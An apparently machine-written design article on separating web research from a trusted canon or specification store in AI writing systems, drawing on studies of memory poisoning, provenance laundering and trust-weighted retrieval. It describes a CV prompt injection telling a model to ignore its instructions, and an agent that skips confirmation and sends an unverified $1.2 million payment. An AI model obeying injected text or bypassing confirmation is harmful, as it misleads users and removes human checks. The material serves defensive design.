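# Keeping web research separate from the trusted knowledge store in AI-assisted writing

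## What a trusted store is and why web findings differ from it

AI writing systems use a language model to draft, continue or revise text. Many of them keep a *trusted store*, a collection of facts that the system treats as settled and that new text must respect, such as the history of an invented world or the approved figures behind a product manual. The trusted store of a fictional world is its *canon*. Many of these systems can also search the web. Web findings may be true and useful, but nobody has decided that the text must respect them. The basic measure is to keep them in a separate *research store*, where nothing counts as settled. It is harder to stop findings from leaving the research store by accident, and to give people a proper way to move one into the trusted store when they want to.

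### What the model reads

Engineers train a language model on a very large body of text until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The model writes by repeating that prediction. Training gives it a good deal of general knowledge, probably including some about Victorian street lighting, but nothing about an unpublished novel or last month's change to a specification. The request has to include that information. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Developers measure the window in tokens. According to Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?*, 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages, and some Claude models accept a million tokens.

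A long series of novels with all its notes can outgrow that, so many systems select the stored facts that seem relevant and supply only those. This selection is called retrieval. SillyTavern's *World Info*, the documentation for a feature of an AI chat and role-play program, describes a simple version. The user writes entries about the world and gives each one keywords. When a keyword appears in the recent messages, the program copies the entry into the model's input, unless the entries already there have used up a shared token budget. The program can also match entries by similarity of meaning, which makes it harder to predict which ones it will include.

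An entry can hold any text, and this mechanism doesn't distinguish a fact of the invented world from a paragraph the user pasted from a website. Putting "from the web, unchecked" in the entry's title wouldn't help, because only the content field reaches the model. Even a correct entry in the right place doesn't guarantee a good result, which according to the documentation depends on how well the model uses the text it receives.

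Web retrieval adds text to the same window. The system sends a query to a search engine and puts the pages or extracts it receives into the input, usually as the output of a "tool", an outside function that the model can call. When the model writes, a canon entry and a sentence from somebody's website are therefore in the same stretch of text. Unless the builder has marked the difference, the model has only their wording to tell them apart.

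### Decided facts and checked facts

*Canon and Worldbuilding Management*, a craft guide for writers of interactive fiction, defines canon as the authoritative truth of a story world. The guide excludes draft ideas, most of what anyone writes for the project, and the author's private notes unless someone has promoted them. So material in the project's files becomes canon only when someone deliberately makes it canon.

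In fiction that somebody is the author, or whoever holds the author's powers in a shared world, and their decision is enough. Stear's *Imaginative and Fictionality Failure* (2015) states the general rule that readers go along with what an author describes, and it becomes true in the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* describes a puzzling limit to this: readers who accept flying cars and talking mice balk when a story presents something monstrous as morally right. Street lamps are clearly among the things readers will accept.

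But no author decides everything about a story, and readers fill in the rest from the real world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) reports a principle that the philosopher Stacie Friend calls the Reality Assumption: whatever is really true is also true in the story, unless the work excludes it. This is why novelists do research, and also why research can go wrong, since the exclusions are easy to miss. The encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher David Lewis. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes works out that a snake killed the victim after climbing down a bell-rope. Many readers identify the snake as a Russell's viper, and Lewis points out that a real one could not climb a rope. A fact-checker would conclude that Holmes was wrong, but readers rightly accept his solution because it is true in the story.

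A non-fiction author has no such power. Critics fault Macaulay's *The History of England* for its departures from fact, as the encyclopedia notes, but similar departures do no harm to Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* as a novel. A fact in a manual or a history counts as settled because someone competent to check it has done so. Some industries have made this checking a formal procedure. MedDeviceGuide, a website on medical device regulation, summarises what the older US quality rules required of manufacturers. Designated people had to review and approve each document before the company issued it, changes also needed approval, and the company had to remove obsolete versions promptly from every place of use.

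That last requirement exists because a checked fact can go out of date while its source page stays the same. For example, FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, a set of questions and answers from the US regulator, gives 2 February 2026 as the date the revised regulation took effect. A 2025 web page that describes the older rules as current law was accurate when it was written, and a search engine may keep returning it for years.

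### The gas-lamp novel

In an invented example, a novel is set in an alternative London where, according to its canon, the streets have only gas lamps until 1890. The author asks the system to draft a scene on the Victoria Embankment in the winter of 1878, and the system looks up how the Embankment was lit.

According to Grace's Guide's *Electric Lighting*, a chronology of the British industry, arc lamps of the kind Pavel Yablochkov had invented stood along the Embankment in 1878, alternating with the original gas lamps so that people could compare the two. The lookup result, that London had electric street lamps in 1878, is therefore correct. But a model that takes this as a fact for the scene will write a white electric glare over the river. That sentence would be historically accurate but wrong for the scene, and the mistake may be serious if the plot needs a lamplighter on the Embankment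 that night.

Web pages do not even agree on when London first had electric street lighting. *Seeing the light*, an article in the Solicitors Journal, dates it to 1881, as an experiment by the Siemens firm. The London Museum's *When did London get electricity?* lists no street lamps earlier than those of Tottenham Court Road, from 1891. The evidence for 1878 is better, because some of it comes from the time. Victorian London's *Electric Light*, a collection of period texts, reproduces an entry from an 1879 London guidebook describing the Embankment trial and its extension. *Electric light on the Thames Embankment 1879*, a page from the Mary Evans picture library, has an engraving of the crowds from *The Graphic* of 4 January 1879.

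Sorting this out is real research, but it has no bearing on the canon. If the system had found only the museum's page, it would have seen nothing before 1891, in apparent agreement with the novel, and might have recorded the canon entry as confirmed. That agreement would be a coincidence, because the entry holds by the author's decision and would still hold if museums contradicted it.

The system can still use the web. Most of what a novelist looks up conflicts with nothing in the canon, so by Friend's principle it is available for use. Some of it may even improve the canon. *Canon and Worldbuilding Management* says every canon fact should have a cause, and Grace's Guide records that gas returned to the Embankment in 1884 because electricity could not compete on cost. In the novel's London, cost could plausibly have brought gas back earlier. The novelist might want that explanation, or might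 prefer a fire, a law, or no explanation.

Other findings are borderline. The 1879 guidebook also reports electric light on the outside of the Gaiety Theatre. A lamp on a theatre's front lights the street, but the canon entry does not make clear whether it counts as a street lamp. More reading about the Gaiety will not resolve this, so someone has to ask the author.

### The pump manual

The non-fiction example, also invented, is a manual for a water pump. The approved specification in the trusted store gives a maximum inlet pressure of 6 bar. A dealer's web page gives 8 bar, which was correct for the previous version of the pump. If the system prints 8, a customer may damage the pump or cause more serious harm.

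If instead the engineer mistyped the specification, and the dealer's page is right that the limit is 8, the trusted store is authoritative but false, just as the gas-lamp entry is for the real London. This is not a defect in the novel, but it is a serious one in the manual, and somebody should correct it soon.

Even so, the system should not print the dealer's figure on its own initiative. In both versions of the story, it has a 6 in the store and a web page with an 8, and it can't tell from those two numbers which version it is in. It can usefully report the conflict to the person who approves specifications. A capable model could often work out the answer from the page's date or the model number on it, which is a good reason to attach its reasoning to the report. But if it printed the dealer's figure itself, it would still be changing a safety figure that somebody else has to answer for.

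So a statement can be true or authoritative without being both. The detail about the 1878 lamps is true but has no authority in the novel, while the mistyped specification has authority even though it is false. A system that keeps a single score for each statement's reliability cannot represent either case.

### What can happen to a finding

The remaining terms are easiest to follow along the path of the lamp finding after the lookup.

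When the system saves a finding in the research store, it should also save the finding's *provenance*, which records where the text came from, by what route, when, and what people or programs did to it on the way. The system uses the route to assign a *provenance label*, which is a level of trust. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes labels of this kind in a study of an open-source memory system for AI agents (programs in which a model acts over many steps and keeps notes between them). What the user types counts as internal, while web content and tool output count as untrusted. Karunanidhi stresses that the label does not measure truth, since an untrusted item may be accurate and an internal one wrong. Labels are practical because the system can assign them without knowing whether a statement is correct.

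Judging a statement's reliability by how it sounds works badly. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tried a method that estimated reliability from wording, and it gave a planted falsehood in a confident tone a score of 0.96.

When the finding is relevant to a scene, the system can show it to the model in a *background block*, a marked part of the input that holds web findings and labels them as not authoritative. This is meant to let the model use the period detail while still following the canon on the lamps. If the author wants the finding in the book's world, a reviewer moves it from the research store to the trusted store, a step called *promotion*. Promotion is always deliberate, and the reviewer needs a procedure for it.

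The main danger is *silent contamination*, in which an unreviewed finding comes to count as settled though nobody decided that it should. Carelessness is enough to cause this. For example, a model summarises its notes at the end of a session and includes the line "London has had electric street lamps since 1878" but omits the web address. A week later the system loads the summary along with the canon, and the line looks like any other fact about the book's world.

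The address vanished through *label loss*, in which an item's origin disappears when a model summarises it, repeats it or passes it through a tool. Security researchers call this laundering. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page tells an agent to resume a certain workflow, and the agent's summary records that workflow as the user's own habit. The paper formalises a remedy, *label inheritance*, known in security research as taint tracking. Text derived from several sources keeps the lowest trust level among them, so a summary that mixes canon with a web page ranks no higher than the web page. The paper applies this rule to each claim separately, so claims that rest on canon alone keep canon's trust level. Only an event that the system itself has recorded, such as a user's confirmation, can raise the level, so the words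 "user-confirmed" in a memory have no effect.

### Hidden instructions and wrong statements

Web text can harm a writing system in two different ways, and most of the security literature is about one of them, instructions aimed at the model. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the developer's instructions and the candidate's text arrive in a single prompt, and the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness and advises builders to limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds.

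The other danger is a plain statement that is wrong, or that is correct but does not apply. Karunanidhi's example is a stored exchange in which an assistant tells a user that they have 15 playlists on a music service when they have 20. The text contains no command or trick, so a filter that looks for commands would miss it. Karunanidhi's filter accepted all 360 such items, which made up little more than one per cent of the memory but did heavy damage to its answers. A filter could catch the error only if it already had the correct number of playlists, and then, as Karunanidhi remarks, it would not need the memory.

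The gas-lamp case is harder still. A filter with access to every archive in London would confirm that the 1878 lamps were genuine and let the statement through, so only a comparison with the canon could stop it.

Rules about whom a model should obey don't settle the matter either. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains how the company gives each instruction an authority level, so that its models can resolve conflicts between what developers and users want. The date of a street lamp is not an instruction, so a model can follow all its instructions in the right order and still put the wrong lamps on the Embankment. Keeping separate stores mainly guards against this second danger, the wrong or inapplicable statement, which is the main concern from here on. Hidden instructions matter where they let a false statement into the trusted store.

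## What happens when web findings and trusted facts share one store

The simplest way to give a writing system web access is to put everything it reads into one store. The builder can still label each item by trust, filter out harmful text on arrival, and rank trusted items higher in searches. Karunanidhi measured how well these precautions work in Aegis, the open-source memory system mentioned earlier. The results are poor, and they are easier to believe because Karunanidhi's company makes Aegis.

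### What 360 false statements did

The study uses LongMemEval, a standard test of how well a chat assistant remembers what a user has told it. Each question comes with its own history of about 50 chat sessions, which contains the answer. Aegis stores each exchange as a separate memory, about 250 per history. For each question, it retrieves the 15 highest-ranked memories, and a language model must answer from those alone or respond that they don't contain the answer. With clean histories, accuracy was 0.860 on all 500 questions and 0.850 on the 120 that Karunanidhi sampled for the attack.

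Three false statements were then added to each of the 120 histories, 360 in all, or 1.2 per cent of the stored memories. Each was a plain conversational claim that gave a wrong answer to the question. A model wrote them in a single pass, with no tuning against the search or the filter. Accuracy fell to 0.300. The search returned all three false statements for nearly every question, and one of them always ranked first.

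The 1.2 per cent is a little misleading because it sounds small, yet each of the 120 questions had three false statements aimed at it. The same 360 statements scattered at random over a large store would have done much less harm, because most of them would have concerned things nobody asked about. The experiment shows that a few entries can easily overturn a correct fact when they contradict it on exactly that point, and that hundreds of other sound entries don't protect it. The 1878 lamp finding contradicts the novel's canon in this way.

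In a later run with the same false statements and no trust ranking, the search found the genuine evidence for 99 per cent of the questions, but accuracy was still only 0.317. The model usually had the right answer in its input, next to three statements that contradicted it. According to Karunanidhi, only part of the loss came from the model adopting the false answer. In the other cases, the contradiction presumably kept it from answering. In a writing system, supplying the right canon entry therefore isn't enough if a conflicting web finding arrives beside it in the same form.

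A statement may be more convincing simply because it is in the store. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes teams of agents with one malicious member. The other agents refuted a wrong correction when that member proposed it directly, but followed it when it came back as a stored record of the team's past successes, even though they could still see the right answer. One agent correctly calculated a net price of $4,210.78, then chose $4,738.42 because the record seemed to fit the task. These are single cases with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

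### What the filter could not see

Aegis checks every memory before storing it. The filter has four stages: a check of length and format, a detector for passwords and personal data, rules for detecting injected instructions, and a language model that classifies suspicious items. On a standard collection of prompt injections hidden in material that an agent reads, the full filter caught 83 per cent. It wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of harmless sentences containing suspicious-looking words, compared with 43 per cent for two widely used detectors. Aegis is good by the standards of such filters, but it blocked none of the 360 false statements.

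The password detector alone was enough to catch 155 of the 208 hidden instructions that the filter caught, because the attacks contained strings that looked like login credentials. The rules for injected instructions added no further catches. The same sensitivity led Aegis to refuse 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges, mostly harmless talk about configuring software. The filter was reacting to textual features that a plain false statement doesn't have.

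A better filter of the same kind would not help, as Karunanidhi argues, because the same sentence, "The maximum inlet pressure is 8 bar", is true of the old pump and false of the new one.

One result seems to point the other way. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, mixed misleading machine-written pages into the search results for 1,000 general knowledge questions. When these pages made up two thirds of the pool, they took 19 per cent of the top ten places under a conventional keyword ranking, but only about 0.1 per cent when a small language model did the ranking. The model may have recognised the errors from what it learned in training, or it may have ranked the pages low for their clickbait style; the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Neither ability would help much against a plainly worded false statement about an unpublished novel,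 because the model's training wouldn't have covered the book and the style wouldn't give the error away.

### Ranking by trust

If false statements get past the filter, the ranking has to keep them away from the model. Aegis gives each memory a score, which is a weighted sum. Three smaller terms, for age, past usefulness and other provenance data, make no difference to the argument, and without them the formula is:

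score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust)

Similarity measures how close a memory is in meaning to the question, with 1 as the maximum. Trust depends only on the label: 0.7 for what the user said and 0 for untrusted material such as web content. A trusted memory therefore has a head start of 0.7 times the trust weight, and an untrusted memory can overcome it by matching the question more closely. The trusted memory stays ahead only while

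similarity gap < (trust weight × trust difference) / similarity weight

Aegis shipped with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false statements used much of the question's wording, and their measured advantage in similarity was 0.32, well over the margin, so the defence made no detectable difference. Karunanidhi admits choosing the weights by intuition, without doing this calculation. With weights of 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, the margin rises to 0.544 and accuracy partly recovers.

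| Store and ranking | Margin | Accuracy | False share of retrieved memories | Questions with a false memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean store | n/a | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| False statements, no trust ranking | 0 | 0.300 | 20% | 100% |
| False statements, shipped weights | 0.175 | 0.317 | 20% | 87% |
| False statements, raised trust weight | 0.544 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

In the gas-lamp novel, suppose the canon entry has a similarity of 0.50 to the request for the Embankment scene and the web finding about electric lamps has 0.82, again a gap of 0.32. The web finding ranks first under the shipped weights, by 0.492 to 0.405, but the canon entry ranks first under the raised weights, by 0.470 to 0.369.

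But under the raised weights, a web finding that matched the request perfectly would score only 0.45, still below the canon entry's score. No web finding can outrank a canon entry whose similarity is above 0.456. Once the store holds 15 canon entries at least that close to the request, as a store about a single city soon will, web findings stop reaching the model.

### When the right answer carries the low label

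In the runs above, only the false statements had the untrusted label, so the label identified falsehoods perfectly. No label based on how a statement arrived will do that in practice. Karunanidhi built two more versions of the histories to remove this advantage.

One version kept the false statements but also labelled as untrusted about a fifth of the exchanges that had no bearing on the answer, so about 94 per cent of the untrusted material was harmless. The raised weights still improved accuracy, from 0.317 to 0.700. Karunanidhi treats 0.700 as an upper bound because reducing the influence of untrusted material also reduced the influence of irrelevant exchanges, without losing anything useful, since none of the relabelled exchanges held an answer.

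The other version contained no false statements, and the exchanges holding the correct answer were labelled untrusted. Accuracy was 0.858 without trust ranking. It fell to 0.042 with the raised weights, because the ranking excluded the right evidence for all 120 questions. The failure was at least visible, since 96 per cent of the responses were statements that the model couldn't answer.

This version is an extreme case, as Karunanidhi says. The loss should be roughly proportional, so if a tenth of the questions depend on untrusted evidence, the system loses about a tenth of its answers. A writing system could be much closer to the extreme than a chat assistant, because a novelist uses it to search the web for things the canon doesn't contain, such as what a lamplighter carried or how the Embankment smelled in winter. Under the raised weights, 15 canon entries vaguely about the Embankment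 would outrank the one page that had the answer.

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight works for a score of this kind, because a weight high enough to stop a closely matching falsehood also excludes untrusted material wholesale. The study tested only two weights, so this is partly extrapolation, and a weight between them might do better than either. The exclusion was also less complete in the original runs, where false statements still took 8.8 per cent of the places at the raised weights, and the paper doesn't explain why. Still, there is little room for compromise, because any margin above 0.32 puts a useful web finding behind every canon entry within 0.32 of it in similarity. In a store about one subject, that is probably most of the entries.

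The paper proposes a quota instead. Untrusted material would get a fixed share of the places in the model's input, so it couldn't gain more by matching the question closely, and trusted material couldn't push it out entirely. Karunanidhi has not built or tested this, and judging by the study's results, the size of the share would probably be a problem. False statements in three of the 15 places were enough to bring accuracy down to 0.300, and a quota of one fifth would have admitted all of them. A quota of one place in 15 would have admitted at most one per question, but it would leave very little room for research. A quota alone also wouldn't mark the untrusted entries for the model.

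### Contamination without an attacker

Karunanidhi planted the false statements on purpose, but a shared store can also fill up with misleading entries when nobody means any harm. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that keep one memory for several users. In its opening example, a user asks a hospital database for last year's patient count and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The assistant remembers this definition and later uses it to give a count to another user, who means the calendar year and sees no sign that anything is wrong.

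Yang and colleagues wrote 34 local conventions of this sort and paired each with up to three later tasks that the assistant could do correctly with a clean memory. The stored convention made the assistant fail in 57 to 71 per cent of runs, depending on the dataset. On one of the two hospital datasets, 98 per cent of the failures were confident wrong answers that a user would have had no reason to question. The researchers chose conventions and tasks that were likely to conflict, so these figures measure how often a conflict causes a failure, not how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

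The lamp finding has the same defect as the patient count. "London had electric street lamps in 1878" is true of the real city, but it becomes harmful when the system stores it without saying that it applies only to the real city.

Cleaning entries before storage helped in some cases more than others. Yang and colleagues had a model rewrite each exchange to remove local conventions. Where the memory held only conversation, the contamination rate fell from 57 to 6 per cent. The hospital assistant also stored the program code behind its earlier answers, and because the convention survived in that code, the rate fell only from 60 to 41 per cent on one dataset and from 71 to 33 on the other. Drafted chapters could cause the same problem in a writing system. If the author deletes the note about electric lamps but the system keeps a drafted scene lit by them, it may later retrieve that scene as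 a model of the book's style and setting and write electric lamps into new scenes.

Such carry-over can have serious effects when the agent can act. In one example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to go ahead with a clean-up without checking first. The agent saves a note to memory that it should not ask for confirmation, and in a later session it sends a payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. A filter for malicious content would have found nothing, because none of the entries in the agent's memory was malicious.

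Errors can also multiply when a system reads its own earlier output. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a store of ten records about an invented company, nine of which gave the same wrong figure. At each of 150 steps, an agent read eight records, answered a question about the figure and added its answer to the store. The wrong figure took over in 173 of 220 runs, sometimes leaving more than 99 per cent of the records false. In most of the other runs, the agent added enough correct answers to reduce the errors to a small minority. Very few runs ended in between, and the first few answers largely determined the outcome.

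A store that starts with nine false records in ten is unusually contaminated, although takeovers were even more common when half the records were false. The rates also depend on how the agent finds its records. The main experiment drew them at random. When Chen and colleagues used similarity search instead, the takeover rate fell by 0.5 for stores that began with one false record in ten. A lightly contaminated store with ordinary similarity search may therefore be much safer than the headline rates suggest.

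One rule meant to prevent takeovers admitted new records only if they agreed with the majority. It made things worse, because once the wrong figure had a majority, the rule rejected every correction. Fifteen verified answers reduced takeovers to 20 per cent when used at the start of a run and to 40 per cent when used at the end. Checking entries soon after they arrive therefore seems more useful than checking the same number later.

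### Circular sourcing

The loop is harder to see when it runs through other people's publications. The cartoonist Randall Munroe coined the word "citogenesis" in 2011 for the Wikipedia version. Someone adds an unsourced claim to an article, a journalist repeats it, and an editor cites the journalist as the source.

In 2009, the Wikipedia article on the Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch, began listing the wrong release year (1991), and the BBC repeated the error in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed, when asked, that the year was 1989, but the error was hard to remove because the BBC usually counts as a reliable source. Editors restored the correct year only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, discussed the mistake in 2019, which gave them a published source to cite.

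The same thing could happen with the pump manual. Suppose one edition prints 8 bar by mistake and several dealers copy the figure onto their websites. When the company prepares the next edition, the system searches the web, finds four pages that give 8 bar, and reports that four sources contradict the specification, even though all four figures come from the company's own misprint.

Errors copied from a source may persist after the source is corrected. In *I accidentally misinformed an AI*, Guay (2025) describes a mistake in an article about copyholders, people who once read manuscripts aloud so that publishers could check the typesetting. Guay corrected the article after an experienced editor wrote in, but Google's AI answer kept giving the mistaken version. The OpenAI and Anthropic systems did not make the error. Guay attributes the error to training data, but an outdated copy of the page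 in Google's index would produce much the same answer.

Language models now write a growing share of what a search returns. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, ran a commercial detector on pages that ChatGPT had cited. It classed 39 per cent as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 43 per cent in June. Such detectors make mistakes, and most of the questions put to ChatGPT asked for comparisons of products or places, which attract AI-generated pages. The June figure for more general questions was 27.5 per cent. The share for a novelist's questions about Victorian lighting may be lower still.

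Druck and Smith also simulated what happens when a model retrieves articles written from its own earlier answers. They asked each question ten times per round. In 80 per cent of 1,528 simulations, the ten answers ended up essentially the same. In one set of comparison questions, 3 per cent had uniform answers at the start. That rose to 23 per cent after a single self-written article replaced one of the original pages, and only to 29 per cent when all the pages were replaced at once. The simulations measured loss of variety, and the surviving answers weren't necessarily wrong. Chance played a large part in which ones survived. In a question about the best video games, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none at the end.

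A builder who monitors only answer quality could miss this. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues added well-written synthetic pages until they made up 67 per cent of the pool. About 80 per cent of the top ten search results were then synthetic, but the accuracy of the final answers stayed between 68 and 70 per cent. This is unsurprising, since the synthetic pages were rewrites of the original ones and on average more accurate. But the ten results were no longer ten independent sources, so a reviewer who counted agreeing pages would count the same material several times.

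The same thing can happen inside an organisation. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), warns that pages agents write for a knowledge base can become outdated or stop matching their evidence, and that two pages may give different versions of the same fact. It recommends showing readers whether a page is generated synthesis or approved documentation.

### From chat memory to authoring

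Karunanidhi measured accuracy only on questions about a person's chats with an assistant, using one memory system and one answering model. How far the results apply to a novel or a manual depends partly on what the model already knows.

A model can't learn from its training how many playlists somebody has or what is canon in an unpublished novel, so it lacks the partial protection that general knowledge gives against false records. Chen and colleagues repeated their simulation with 36 real facts. When every retrieved record was false, the agents copied the falsehood 71 per cent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 per cent for those they knew best. With the invented company, they copied it almost always, about 30 points more often than for the least-known real facts. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, which tested 20 models, also found that models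 tend to correct injected facts that conflict with what they have learned. In this respect, a canon is at least as vulnerable as a chat memory.

The alternative London may be more vulnerable than a wholly invented world. If the model's training data covered the Embankment trial, its general knowledge will agree with the web finding rather than the canon. A fantasy city with no real counterpart doesn't have this problem, and neither does a new pump, although the training data may have covered the old one.

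The similarity gap is harder to apply here, because the false statements in the experiment answered the questions almost in the questions' own words, which a page about Victorian lighting won't do. Web findings will probably still tend to resemble the scene request more than canon entries that the author wrote years earlier, because the system writes its search query from the request and the search engine picks pages that match the query. The size of that advantage in practice is unknown, but a builder can easily measure it by running some real requests and comparing the similarity scores of the canon entries and web findings retrieved.

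Drafting also differs from answering questions. In the test, the model was asked directly for the disputed fact and was allowed to decline. A request for a scene on the Embankment doesn't mention lamps, but the scene needs some kind of light on the river. The model uses whatever is in its input and is unlikely to say that its sources disagree. A wrong lamp in a good paragraph is also easier to overlook than a wrong answer to a question.

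Many canons are small enough to fit whole into the model's input. The system then doesn't have to rank canon entries, so the calculation with the weights no longer matters. The accuracy of 0.317 is still relevant, since it comes from the run where the search had found the right evidence 99 per cent of the time. Loading the entire canon guarantees that the gas-lamp entry is in the input, but the model can still choose the electric lamps if they are there too, in the same form.

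## Setting up the stores and deciding who may write to them

The builder should first list every way the system saves text, because locking the trusted store won't block a route the builder has missed. The builder can then choose the stores, the statuses an item can have, and the permissions.

### The routes into storage

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which an AI agent writes to its long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content. The last column applies them to the gas-lamp novel.

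| Channel | Trigger | What decides the content | How the 1878 electric lamps could get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to store something | The request itself | A web page about the lamps includes the words "remember this for future sessions" |
| Standing policy | Any incoming text | The model's judgement of what fits the policy | The policy is to save important facts about the setting |
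| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising instructions and the model | The summary lists the lamps among the facts of the scene |
| Experience to procedure | A task that looks reusable | The model's judgement of which steps to keep | The model saves a routine for Embankment scenes that includes the lamps |

Dash and colleagues planted false statements and instructions in material that two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, read during ordinary tasks. The attack most like a wrong web finding was a false statement written as plain fact, without a command. HERMES, which saves freely, stored 64.5 per cent of these statements, compared with 8 per cent for OpenClaw, which saves sparingly. HERMES also loads its saved memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for an entry. Multiplying the share of statements stored by the share of stored statements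 that affected a later session gives an overall success rate for the attack of about 27 per cent on HERMES and 0.5 per cent on OpenClaw.

Both agents ran on the same model, so the gap comes from how they were built. Dash and colleagues attribute it mainly to the memory policies. For email, Slack and web pages, the test put the planted text in a block marked as untrusted external data. The results aren't split by type of material, but HERMES's rates were high enough to suggest that the marking did little to stop the model from saving what it read.

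All four channels go through the model, but a writing system usually has other routes that don't, such as a script that imports old notes, an indexer that scans the project folder, or a colleague who edits an entry by hand. Restoring a backup is also a write, and it can bring back entries the author has since removed.

### Doing without the web

The most drastic layout excludes web findings. In *DeepWriter*, Mao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a writing assistant for specialised fields such as finance and medicine that works only from documents chosen beforehand. They avoid web pages, which they say vary in quality and can weaken a document that relies on them. The system extracts text, tables and images from PDFs and stores them by document, page and short passage, along with the file and page details. It then writes a report section by section and can cite the paragraph that supports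 a claim.

Mao and colleagues compared DeepWriter with STORM and Co-STORM, two systems that research their articles on the web. They judged the results comparable overall, although DeepWriter did worse on three of the five dimensions. The effect of working offline can't be separated from the effect of the model, because DeepWriter ran on Qwen2-7B, a small model, and the other two ran on GPT-4o. Mao and colleagues also claim better factual accuracy, but their published scoring criteria cover interest, organisation, focus and breadth, not accuracy.

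For a novel, a curated offline library still has to stay apart from the canon, because it is a research store with better sources. A good history of street lighting will mention the same electric lamps on the Embankment.

The pump manual is a better candidate for a system without web access. If everything in the manual should come from approved specifications and drawings, web access adds little, and the builder should probably leave it out. Somebody still has to approve the files in the folder, because a company PDF could be the specification for the previous pump.

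### One store with statuses

A builder who does need the web can keep everything in one store and give each item a status. LoreForge, a program for building fictional worlds, labels its entries this way. According to its *Best Practices*, each entry is draft, canon or archived, and the program gives the model only canon entries as established facts. Drafts hold unfinished ideas, and the archive holds old versions and cut material. The one exception is that the model has to read a draft when an author asks it to expand one.

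*Canon and Worldbuilding Management* defines four statuses for facts. Writers can use a *canonical* fact directly. A *provisional* fact is an assumption that they mark and verify later. A *proposed* fact is a suggestion that nobody should rely on yet, and a *rejected* fact is explicitly not canon.

The last of these is easy to leave out, but without it the system may find the 1878 lamps again next month and propose them again. The lamp on the front of the Gaiety Theatre would be "proposed" until the author decides whether it counts as a street lamp. "Provisional" is riskier because a chapter may already depend on the assumption, which looks like canon if the mark disappears. Neither scheme has a natural place for web pages that the system has saved but nobody has proposed for anything. Most findings will be of this kind, and they need their own status, such as "research".

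A status protects the canon only if every query filters on it. The status is just a word in a database field, so a query without the condition "status is canon" returns the findings too. Suppose the novelist's system reads the store in five places: a keyword search, a search by meaning, a contradiction check, the end-of-session summary and an export for the editor. If somebody adds the export later and forgets the condition, it will present the electric lamps to the editor as facts about the book's world. The program reports no error, because a query that returns too much still runs normally.

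Links between entries are easy to overlook. LoreForge automatically includes connected entries when the model writes about any one of them, but its documentation doesn't make clear whether this covers a draft connected to a canon entry. An author could test this by putting an odd invented detail in such a draft and checking whether it appears in the output.

The builder can reduce the risk by writing the condition only once, in a view. Most databases support views, which are saved queries that programs can read as if they were tables. If the model's tools can read a view containing only canon, but not the table behind it, a query that omits the condition will still return only canon.

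With a single store, promoting a finding changes one field and leaves its history attached, and one query can check for conflicts between findings and canon. But a careless bulk edit can turn a thousand findings into canon at once.

### Separate stores

The alternative is to put canon and findings in different databases or folders. *Synthesis Layer, Why I Didn’t Build a Wiki*, by the blogger and novelist elfrederick, describes such a system for both fiction and articles. People maintain the canon database of characters, places and the rules of the world, which the model can read but never writes to. The model writes chapters and articles, and keeps its own records in two other databases. It uses synthesis.db to record what each chapter established and how each article used its sources, and notes.db to record lessons about how to write, such as the author's corrections to a character's voice.

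The post replies to proposals for a wiki that the model writes and maintains, and its main argument is about who enforces the rules. An instruction in a prompt relies on the model to follow it in every session, but a database can refuse the write. In this system, for example, the database rejects a note with no project attached and a chapter record whose narrator isn't in the table of characters. As elfrederick acknowledges, a false entry still gets through if it meets the database's rules.

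That matters most for the chapter records. Each new session loads them along with the canon, because the next chapter has to follow from the last one. If the model put electric lamps in chapter six, its record of that chapter may include them, and chapter seven will then repeat them even though the canon database hasn't changed. Chapter records become a trusted store when the system treats them as settled, so the author should confirm them before later sessions rely on them, or the system should load them with a lower trust level than the canon.

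If the program searches both stores and merges the results into one list by relevance, canon entries and web pages compete for the same places again, and the ranking problem that Karunanidhi measured comes back. Keeping the stores separate also means that promoting a finding requires copying it from one to the other, so the copy needs a link to the original.

The two stores can be on the same machine. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* describes how the cloud company's memory service for agents divides a single store into partitions, each with a folder-like path. An agent's permissions list the paths it may use, and the authorisation system denies requests for any other path, regardless of what the model generates. A novelist working alone could get much the same protection from two folders if the agent can't write to the one containing the canon.

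Separate stores are the better default for most systems with web access because mistakes are easier to notice. If someone forgets a condition in a shared store, findings get in and the author may not notice for months, whereas forgetting to connect separate stores leaves findings out, and the author will soon ask where the research went. Statuses are still useful inside the research store to distinguish new findings from proposed and rejected ones.

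### Who may write what

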